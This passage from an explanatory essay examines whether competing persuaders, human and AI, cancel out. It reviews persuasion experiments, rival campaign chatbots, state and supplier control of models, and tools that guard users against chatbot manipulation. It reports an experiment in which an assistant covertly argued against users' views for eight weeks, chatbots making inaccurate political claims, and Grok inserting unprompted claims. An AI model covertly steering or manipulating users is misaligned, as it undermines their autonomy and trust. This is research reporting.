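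Their second study, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), varied the time between opposing messages. One topic was the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law that people could see as a protection against attacks or as a threat to civil liberties. When participants received both messages together, the messages cancelled each other out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

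Suppose one message raises a person's opinion by 10 points, and half of that effect has worn off when an equally strong opposing message arrives. The second message lowers the opinion by 10 points, leaving it five points below where it began. Both sides were equally persuasive and each reached the person once, but the later message had more effect on the final opinion because the earlier one had partly worn off.

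People who processed the messages more deliberately showed the reverse pattern. They formed stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first. Order still mattered for them because careful thought helped them hold on to an opinion, even one they had formed after hearing only one side.

Most voters hear the two parties at different times, so the experiments with simultaneous messages probably make competition look more effective than it is. A last-minute message is a particular problem because the other side may have no time to answer. An AI system could write an answer within seconds, but the campaign would still have to get voters to read it.

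### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Participants in those experiments read whatever the researchers gave them. Outside the laboratory, people can avoid the other side, and many regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News do. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had found that campaign contact had no average effect, offered randomly chosen regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of the rival channel CNN each week for a month. They report the results in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

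Most of the viewers were committed Republicans with good reason to distrust CNN, but it changed their minds on a range of subjects. Compared with viewers who did not receive the offer, they were about five percentage points more likely to believe that some people suffer from long Covid and about six points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States. Their attitudes changed as well as their beliefs, with support for voting by mail rising by about seven points.

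CNN did this mainly by covering different stories, not by rebutting Fox. It gave more time to the pandemic, while Fox gave more to violent protests, so participants learned about things that their usual channel had left out. This exposed some of Fox's selective reporting, and participants became more likely to agree that Fox would not report something bad that Donald Trump had done.

The effects had largely disappeared about two months later, by which time most participants had gone back to their old viewing habits. CNN was available to them before and after the experiment, but they watched a lot of it only while somebody was paying them to. A competing source can't offset a persuader's influence on people who don't listen to it, and the people who most need to hear it may be the least likely to choose it.

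### Rival candidates' chatbots in three elections

Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues studied rival AI persuaders in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, each participant talked by text with an AI model randomly assigned to support one of the two leading candidates. These were Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in the United States, Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in Poland.

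The American conversations lasted three rounds and about six minutes. The researchers told the model to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) notes, so this was a fairer test of vigilance than a conversation with a disguised persuader. The table shows the results for people who initially opposed the candidate the chatbot was promoting, and how many participants switched to supporting that candidate.

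| Election | Participants | Shift towards the chatbot's candidate, on a 0 to 100 scale | Switched to that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points for Harris, about 2 for Trump | About 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |

Accounts of the American experiment disagree about how far each chatbot moved voters. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a report from Cornell, the senior researchers' university, says the Harris chatbot moved Trump voters 3.9 points and the Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.51. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* puts the second figure at more than two. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reverses the pattern, with Harris voters moving almost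 four points and Trump voters about 2.3. The reversal is probably a mistake, since Futurism reports that the Harris chatbot changed the vote of one participant in 21 and the Trump chatbot one in 35.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that even the American effects were several times larger than those of television advertisements, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month. Chatbots that supported a participant's own candidate strengthened her views only slightly.

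The larger shifts in Canada and Poland suggest that chatbots have more influence where opinions are less settled. Carney had never held elected office before 2025, whereas most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier. Shifts also reached double digits in a related Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. But Americans' views of Trump may be hard to change because people weigh new claims against what they already know, or because both parties have been arguing about him for a decade, so either safeguard could explain even this contrast.

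The chatbots mostly used polite argument and factual claims. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that telling the models not to use facts and evidence cut their persuasiveness by about half in one trial. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. The researchers checked the claims with an AI system that they validated against professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference in accuracy between the two sides.

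Gordon Pennycook, one of the senior researchers, compares this with earlier findings that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge. Whatever the cause, the instruction to stick to facts did not work equally well for both sides. Competition would correct the imbalance only if the other side's chatbot or someone else pointed out the errors to the people who had read them.

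### If both campaigns use chatbots

Broockman has suggested that such chatbots may offset each other if both sides use them. Going by the American figures, if each campaign's chatbot reached the same number of the other candidate's supporters, Harris would gain 3.9 points for every 1.5 to 2.3 that Trump gained. Trump's chatbot would therefore offset about 40% to 60% of the effect of Harris's. It would have to reach roughly twice as many people to offset all of it.

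Individual voters would still change their views. Trump supporters would have warmed to Harris, and Harris supporters to Trump, in separate conversations that the other group did not hear. It is debatable whether this is bad, because people who think a little better of the opposing candidate may also be less hostile to that candidate's supporters.

The objection to Broockman's suggestion is that opposing campaigns may differ in strength and reach. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that more sophisticated models could give powerful actors a "substantial persuasive advantage".

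Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither messages customised to the reader nor interactive messages that encouraged people to think the issue through were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. If so, a party with detailed records on every voter would gain little by feeding them to its chatbot, which makes a persistent advantage look somewhat less likely. In a much larger study, Hackenburg and colleagues found roughly the same for customisation, but they found conversation more persuasive than a written message.

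No participant in these studies talked to rival chatbots. Lin and colleagues gave each participant one advocate, and so did Hackenburg and colleagues. The obvious next experiment would let voters talk to both campaigns' chatbots, varying the order and the time between conversations, but nobody seems to have published one. The claim that rival chatbots would cancel out is therefore still an extrapolation from older experiments like Chong and Druckman's.

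### Two AI debaters and one judge

Research on AI debate comes closest to that missing experiment. AI safety researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They have two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, then check whether a person who knows less than either model picks the correct answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue for opposing answers to questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters had read the stories and could quote passages, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. The models are now old, but one result is still relevant to current ones. When the researchers selected for more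 persuasive debaters on both sides, judges became more accurate, so the added persuasiveness helped the correct answer more than the false one.

Earlier work was less encouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people human-written arguments for two competing answers to difficult reading questions. The arguments did not help people choose correctly, even when each side could respond to the other. Khan and colleagues' result may therefore depend on features such as the verified quotations.

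Judges of a story also have no prior opinion to defend. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream views about the pandemic, and people sceptical of those views, to judge disputed claims about Covid-19. Judges were about 10% more accurate after hearing two AI advisers on opposite sides than after hearing one. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views and about 5% for sceptics.

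The judges learned something from the contest, but the setting favoured competition. Each judge had agreed to pay attention and heard both sides at once, with equal time, on a question that had a correct answer. There may be no correct answer for a voter choosing between lower taxes and better hospitals, and debate experiments do not show whether two rival persuaders would leave her with the preference she started with.

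### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns began using AI persuaders on a noticeable scale in the 2026 American midterm elections. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes companies that train chatbots to answer voters' questions by text message. A human usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of the companies, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. In July 2026, it was about halfway to its target of more than 100.

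Both parties had access to the technology, but Republicans adopted it faster. In a March 2026 survey cited in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), 64% of Republican political consultants used AI at work every day, compared with 49% of Democratic ones. Those figures cover all uses of AI, including data analysis. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Google's Gemini. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Javaid that AI's environmental footprint and its effects on workers and unions make it a harder issue for Democrats.

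Some Democrats used AI chatbots to text voters despite their doubts about AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in heavily Republican West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lacked local support. His campaign still used the chatbots, which he said was probably its most complicated decision. Competition can push reluctant campaigns into using a persuasive tool, which makes the two sides more equal but also exposes voters to more persuasion.

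The scale was still small. Vector Political, another of the companies, told Javaid it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange 10 or more texts. By those figures, 0.5% to 2% of the people a campaign contacts have a conversation resembling the ones in the experiments. If each of them moved by four points, as Trump voters did when they talked to the Harris chatbot, the average shift among everyone contacted would be 0.02 to 0.08 points. The people who reply may also already be supporters.

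Private conversations are also hard for an opponent to answer. A television advertisement is public, so the other campaign can respond to it and journalists can check it. A chatbot can give each voter a different argument, and only the campaign and its supplier have all the transcripts. The companies say their clients prefer not to talk about using AI, partly to keep their methods secret and partly because they don't know how the public would react.

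Disclosure rules address only part of this problem. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are dealing with a virtual assistant. That protects voters from mistaking a machine for a volunteer, but it doesn't let the opposing campaign see or correct the assistant's messages.

### Competing to shape a chatbot's answer

Campaigns also tried to influence the general-purpose chatbots that voters consult on their own. Reuters obtained a proposal that Visigent, a Texas firm, wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts (carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, 2026). The firm suggested creating hundreds of policy pages that chatbots could easily use, paying for material on websites that chatbots already cite, and posting on Reddit and YouTube. It would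 then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until those answers reflected Minogue's platform. His campaign did not respond to questions, so it is unclear how much of the plan, if any, it adopted.

Democrats were doing similar work. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes CampSight, a system built by the liberal-leaning organisation Run for Something that shows candidates what chatbots tell people about them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study for Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. In Georgia's Senate race, chatbots repeatedly cited Democrat Jon Ossoff's website because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled, which gave him an advantage over Republican Mike Collins. But the study found that chatbots described the Republican case on the economy more coherently,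 because Republicans had presented it more consistently.

The contest gave each side a reason to publish more information. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that policy positions, once brief blurbs, were becoming far more detailed. Voters and opponents can read those pages too. One candidate for a transport board in the Denver area found that chatbots didn't recognise his race. To get it listed on the election website Ballotpedia, he arranged profiles there for himself and his opponents, which served his own interest but also helped voters find out about his rivals.

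But consistency, clear labelling and repetition across many sites helped a message get into an answer, and a false claim can have all three. Chong and Druckman's participants gave more weight to strong arguments than to frequent ones. A chatbot that assembles its answer from whatever it finds may not do the same, so a campaign that can afford hundreds of pages could gain an advantage it would not have with a careful reader.

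Stocktonia reports a case study that named unflattering chatbot answers as a factor in Tom Steyer's defeat in California's 2026 primary for governor, where he finished third after spending more than $200 million of his own money. Nobody has shown how many votes the answers changed, and the chatbots may have been repeating doubts that voters already had. Still, his defeat shows that a large spending advantage doesn't guarantee success.

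Even the number of people who consult chatbots about politics is uncertain. Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship told Reuters that about 25% of eligible voters had asked one about a candidate when deciding how to vote, which would be around 60 million people. The Orchestra study estimated that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics a week. At that rate, it would take almost two years for 60 million people to ask one question each, so at least one of the estimates is probably very inaccurate.

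When a chatbot combines the two campaigns' material into one answer, a voter may hear from both sides without being able to tell which one supplied a particular claim. This resembles Kwiek's model, in which competition can leave people less informed. Citations help if the voter follows them. Otherwise she has to trust that the chatbot weighed the two sides fairly.

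## What happens when one source controls what people hear?

A voter who gets both campaigns' arguments through one chatbot depends on whoever controls that chatbot. Governments have had similar power over radio, schools and television. Economists have measured its effects by comparing people reached by a broadcast or an uncensored website with people who weren't. Some of these effects are far larger than the effects of campaign advertising, but they depend heavily on what people already believed.

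### Radio, schools and television under one owner

The Nazis took control of German radio in 1933, but its transmitters stayed where they were. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used this change to separate the effect of radio from other influences on the vote. They estimated how well each area could receive broadcasts, then compared votes in areas with good and poor reception. While Weimar governments controlled political news on the radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where reception was good. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before the last competitive election, the pattern reversed, and the Nazis gained more in those areas. Their national vote rose from 33% to 44%. Radio was only one reason, since the Nazis were also arresting and beating their opponents.

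Once the Nazis were in power, their broadcasts helped them recruit party members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places with little.

Schooling had a longer-lasting effect. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) analysed surveys of Germans' views of Jews from 1996 and 2006. Half a century after the regime fell, the share of committed antisemites was two to three times as high among people who grew up under it as in the whole population. The increase was greatest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. These people had also been through the Hitler Youth and grown up with Nazi films and radio, so the study measures the effect of their whole upbringing, not just schooling.

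Hitler had been much less persuasive while he had competition. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (2018), Peter Selb and Simon Munzert found that his speeches between 1927 and 1933 had almost no effect on the Nazi vote. The one exception was the 1932 presidential runoff, which followed a short, intense and one-sided campaign.

In 1999, NTV was Russia's only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared areas with and without its signal. They estimated that NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. The loss was large for the government's party, which won about 23% of the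 vote nationally.

The radio and television studies compare places that could receive a source with places that couldn't, but people don't always use a source they can receive. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free software for getting past China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. The researchers then paid some students to answer quizzes about stories on those sites. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. They became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and trusted their government less, and some changed their plans for the future. Little of what they learned spread to other students.

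The Fox News viewers stopped watching CNN when researchers stopped paying them, but Chen and Yang's students kept reading uncensored news after their incentives ended. The students had apparently not known what they were missing. A government can therefore leave a few gaps in its censorship with little effect on what people hear, as long as people have no particular reason to use them.

### Mercier's reading of propaganda

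In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argues that even totalitarian propaganda mostly failed when it met prior opposition. Drawing on historians such as Ian Kershaw, he says that Nazi propaganda could build on existing prejudices but did not win Germans over to the killing of disabled people or make left-wing workers fond of the party. The backlash against antisemitic broadcasts in more tolerant places strongly supports his argument, as does the greater effect of indoctrination in districts with an antisemitic past.

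The Russian result, a change of nearly nine points, is harder to reconcile with the claim that people are largely immune to mass persuasion. Mercier could reply that the government's party was only a few months old, so few voters had firm opinions about it, and that voters who change their minds after hearing new facts are not being gullible. Both points are fair, but those same voters would have made a different choice without NTV, and they would not have learned what the state channels left out through vigilance alone.

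The children of the 1930s are a more serious difficulty. Listeners check a claim against what they already believe, and a nine-year-old who hears the same thing from her teacher, her youth leader and the radio has little to check it against. Prior opposition protects people who had a chance to form it, and the longer one source controls what a society hears, the fewer such people there will be.

None of these studies separates a change in what people cared about from a change in what they thought was true. Votes and denunciations are better evidence than ratings because they are actions, but someone may denounce a neighbour because propaganda has given her a false belief, a new hatred or a reason to expect a reward.

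### A state that controls its citizens' models

A government can control chatbots much as it controls broadcasters. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Journalists who tried the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025 found that it would not discuss the Tiananmen Square killings. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will generally have little effect on public opinion, but even it counts state control of AI development among the greater dangers.

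A user who gets a refusal can at least tell that something is being withheld. A chatbot could instead give her a fluent, accurate and friendly account of 1989 that left out the killings, and answer her follow-up questions the same way, which a blocked web page can't do. But radio reached people who had not asked for it, whereas a chatbot mostly responds to what its user brings up. If she never asks about politics, she may never encounter its version of history.

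Chen and Yang's study of students suggests that foreign competition is a weak remedy here. A citizen could use a foreign chatbot through the same kind of software, but she would need a reason to suspect that her own had left something out. Chatbots subject to one country's controls can also influence people in other countries. According to a Sensor Tower figure in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, and DeepSeek's developer is subject to China's rules.

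### A supplier that decides which side its models will argue

In a democracy with free media, a company that supplies AI models could tilt a debate without owning a newspaper or backing a party. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion may come to depend on who has access to the most capable AI. Equal access would not fully solve this problem, because the company also decides what its models will argue and how well.

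Imagine two campaigns that rent the same model on the same terms and each reach 60% of voters. The supplier has trained the model in such a way that it moves people 12 points when it argues for a new tax and 7 points when it argues against one. If the effects add up, then

Net effect = 0.6 × (12 − 7) = 3 percentage points

in favour of the tax. The losing campaign could spend more to reach more people, but it would need more than 100% of voters to draw level (0.6 × 12 / 7 = 1.03).

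The figures are invented, but the mechanism is real. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly refused, so OpenAI's training had determined which side would win. Most people will be glad of that, but the same training methods would also work on political topics such as a tax or a trade union. A supplier can also create an imbalance without intending to. In the experiments on campaign advertisements, leading models were considerably better at arguing for policies than against them, probably for reasons unrelated to anyone's politics.

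*Sophistry on Steroids?*, by the philosopher Robin McKenna, gives the most developed version of this argument. People cannot think up every argument themselves, so they depend on what McKenna calls a "marketplace of arguments", supplied by friends, newspapers, think tanks and universities. Ideally, that market offers a fair sample of the good arguments on each side. Human suppliers need time to produce an argument and find readers for it, while a company with a leading model can produce thousands in minutes. Very few companies can afford to build such a model, and those few could therefore determine which arguments people encounter, even if every argument were sound and the companies meant well.

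McKenna largely accepts Mercier's view that people are hard to persuade, and he doubts that AI will become vastly more persuasive than humans. He worries instead about how much persuasion AI can produce and who owns the AI. This argument is harder for a sceptic to dismiss, because vigilance helps people judge the arguments they hear but does little to make up for arguments that nobody gave them.

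Still, dominating the supply of arguments is harder than producing a lot of them. People have no more time to read than before. A campaign that dislikes one company's model can rent another's or train a freely available one. In the 2025 British experiments, such training was enough to make a model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A campaign can also notice an outright refusal and complain about it in public, but it is less likely to notice that a model argues its case a little worse than its opponent's. Detecting that would require testing the model on both sides with a large sample of listeners.

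Even then, people would disagree about what a fair balance is. McKenna's example is moral philosophy, where those who think there are moral facts and those who think there are none will each expect the best arguments to favour their own side. He expects similar disputes over any rules for persuasive AI. A supplier that refuses to argue for falsehoods has to decide what is false, and one that argues every side equally well will have to help conspiracy theorists.

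### One assistant in a market with many

Most people in rich democracies can choose among several assistants. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026. 44% of adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants by a researcher at the company Profound, found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%.

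Estimates of how many people rely on a single chatbot depend on what counts as use. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 86% of American users had one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% had two and 3% had three or more, counting only apps that a person opened at least five times in a month. Zou found that four in five users had tried a second assistant and about 43% chose different assistants for different tasks. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6% of 170 active users kept to a single platform, but that sample was unusually keen on technology.

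Zou's 43% overstates how many people hear from competing assistants. Somebody who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about politics uses two assistants but gets only one answer to each question. The assistants can correct each other only if she asks both the same question.

Competition for customers doesn't ensure that each person hears competing views. If ten assistants, each with its own slant, split the market equally and each customer uses only one, each customer hears one slant. This is true even if customers can leave at any time and an economist would call the market healthy. Competition disciplines the firms only over things that customers notice, such as speed, price and obvious mistakes, and a person with one assistant has nothing to compare its slant with.

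Different slants also won't cancel out on average unless they reach equal numbers of people. Suppose 58% of users mainly use an assistant that moves them 5 points in one direction, and another 25% mainly use one that moves them 5 points in the other. Average opinion among all users would still move by (0.58 − 0.25) × 5 = 1.65 points.

Switching assistants gets harder with time because, as Zou points out, an assistant accumulates conversations, preferences and files that the user would lose. People also tend to trust the assistants they use more. Among those who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT the gap was 24 points. These gaps don't show that use creates trust, since satisfied people are more likely to keep using a product. But most people get their answers from a source they already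 trust, and Jones and colleagues found that an AI with a record of being right could then talk people out of correct answers.

### Voters who asked a chatbot in 2026

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot for the 2026 American midterms with ChatGPT. The chatbot declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson called it "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such conversations may leave people more confident without teaching them much. He added that biases are hard to identify because companies don't disclose how they train their models or choose sources.

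Other voters got a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in Los Angeles's mayoral primary. She asked Claude for strategic options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman advanced. The voter had supplied the goal herself, so Claude's advice concerned her beliefs about how to achieve it, not her basic preferences, but it still bore directly on her vote.

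Four of the five chatbots NPR tested just before the election gave lists of candidates to vote for, but only when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

Estimates of how many people get political information from chatbots vary widely. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% planned to do so. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56% of adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so 44% did at least occasionally. But 63% said they were uncomfortable using one to choose a candidate. That discomfort is a kind of vigilance, but it may not extend to someone who asks only for a comparison of the candidates and then decides for herself.

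The choice of assistant affected accuracy even on plain facts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, assessed 2,400 prompts and responses about the election from six assistants. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers to English questions 89% of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time and twice got the date of the election wrong. In a separate study that Bot Mutiny summarises, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. A voter who used only one assistant could not tell whether it was the best or the worst, but comparing its answers with another assistant's would often have revealed a mistake.

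### Eight weeks of hidden steering

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. A company that wanted to influence its users would do better to be subtle, and a large field experiment has tested whether subtle influence works.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People used it for four weeks, and some brought over a summary of their preferences from their previous assistant. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each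 person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and at the end of the eight weeks, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the scheme, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation by 21 points.

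This is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, but it mainly reflects a lack of opportunity to persuade. Across more than 92,000 conversations with the steering assistant, 40% of participants never saw basic income mentioned. Exposure was even lower until the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Participants assigned to hear arguments in favour averaged three conversations that mentioned it, and those assigned to hear arguments against averaged 1.8. If only people who saw a mention were affected, the effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect, so passing remarks seem to be weak even when people see them.

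Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that customers and regulators could then respond. Another of their experiments makes this less certain. Before the main test, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented it favourably to some and gave others a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The assistant didn't have to introduce the subject because the user had raised it, as voters do when they ask about their ballots.

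Suppose, very roughly, that half of adults use an AI assistant and that one supplier provides the main assistant for 58% of them. A 1-point change among that supplier's users would move the whole public by 0.5 × 0.58 × 1 = 0.3 points. Now suppose that 15% of voters ask their assistants about a little-known ballot measure, and that the 58% of them who use this supplier shift by 21 points. The result moves by 0.15 × 0.58 × 21 = 1.8 points. The second estimate is on the high side, because few people would ask about any one measure and an assistant that argued openly against its users would soon attract attention. But it suggests that the people who ask for advice matter more than the much larger number who don't.

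Eight weeks is also short compared with the years over which some expect AI to change people's preferences. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, but they covered only one policy. A supplier that wanted people to rely on it more, or to value convenience over privacy, would have a chance to encourage this in almost every conversation.

### Can an assistant guard its user?

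An assistant could also defend a user against persuasion. It doesn't get tired, it can check a statistic while she is still reading, and it could warn her that the person recommending a toothpaste earns a commission. For this to work, the assistant has to be good at judging what a speaker wants, which vigilance theorists consider the central task.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a mathematical account of how a rational listener would allow for motives. It assumes that a speaker values each possible outcome at

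R = λ · R(listener) + (1 − λ) · R(speaker)

where R(listener) and R(speaker) are what each of them gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. If a useless toothpaste costs the shopper 2 and earns the speaker a commission of 5, a good friend with λ = 0.9 values the sale at −1.8 + 0.5 = −1.3 and keeps quiet. A salesman with λ = 0.1 values it at −0.2 + 4.5 = 4.3 and recommends it. A recommendation from the friend is therefore evidence that the toothpaste works, while the salesman would have recommended it anyway.

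In short, simple scenarios about finance, property and medicine, leading models such as GPT-4o came close to this ideal. The researchers varied who was giving advice and what that person stood to gain, and the models' judgments correlated with the rational ones at about 0.8 to 0.9. The correlation fell below 0.2 when the researchers used transcripts of 300 real YouTube sponsorship messages with the brand names removed. Reminding the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised it, but only to 0.31 at most. The models also did worse on longer messages, which makes them less useful for guarding against chatbots that persuade people by saying a lot.

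Some models that reason at length before answering did worse even in the simple scenarios. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. All these models are old now, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results suggest that a model can pass a simple test of vigilance but fail to be vigilant about an ordinary advertisement.

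In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a program that monitors a person's conversation with a chatbot and uses a cartoon dog to warn them of flattery, favouritism towards a brand and other manipulative tactics. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the program and 53.7% when it warned them as each tactic appeared. A version that made people write a reply to each warning and two that briefed them in advance had no clear effect.

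The successful warnings changed what people did, though people still followed more than half of the bad advice. The warnings did not make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never did, and awareness was no higher with the guard than without it. The experiment had only about 30 people in each group and concerned travel and work, where people may care less about being steered than they do in politics.

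*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics as it uses them. Participants' beliefs shifted less, but many kept talking to the chatbot without resisting. The researchers worry about a "protective honeypot", in which people feel safe continuing the conversation because they have a safeguard.

A guard creates a new risk because its user has to trust it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that a faulty monitor can lead people away from accurate information, and a dishonest one could do so on purpose. In the earlier toothpaste example, the manufacturer publishes only its five good trials and a rival publishes the five bad ones. If the shopper's assistant hides the rival's trials as misleading, she ends up 78% sure that the product works instead of 10%. Competition brought out both sets of trials, but her guard kept her from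 seeing one of them. She has also stopped checking sources herself because she relies on the guard to do it. The guard's supplier now controls both safeguards that the sceptics rely on, which are competition between persuaders and the shopper's own vigilance.

Some designs reduce this risk. A guard that adds warnings instead of filtering messages leaves the rival's evidence in view. Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept their guard separate from the chatbot it watched and based it on a freely available model that could eventually run on the user's own computer, so the chatbot's supplier need not control it. A guard from another company helps less if the two companies' models make the same mistakes. A simpler measure, which doesn't require anyone to trust a second AI, is to warn people once and leave the judgment to them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political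 persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 people in total, in which a general warning that chatbots can be persuasive and one-sided gave some protection. The announcement in *Just the Facts*, by contrast, had no detectable effect.

A person who lets an assistant screen what she reads may have trouble finding out that it is failing. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people did not learn to distrust an AI that was always wrong unless the researchers showed them the right answers. An assistant that screens everything a person reads also controls whether she sees the right answers.

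## What happens when rival AI systems say the same thing?

A voter who doubts her chatbot can ask another company's chatbot the same question. The second answer protects her only if the two chatbots make different mistakes, since otherwise it repeats the error she was trying to catch. Across the public as a whole, rival assistants also don't offset one another if they all slant the same way, however many there are.

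### What five sources are worth

Imagine that the voter asks several assistants how much a new tax would cost her household, and averages their estimates. Each estimate misses the true figure by some amount. Let σ² be the variance of those errors (the average of their squares), and let ρ be the correlation between any two assistants' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average of n estimates is then

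σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

This follows from adding the n variances, each σ², to the n(n − 1) covariances between different assistants, each ρσ², and dividing by n².

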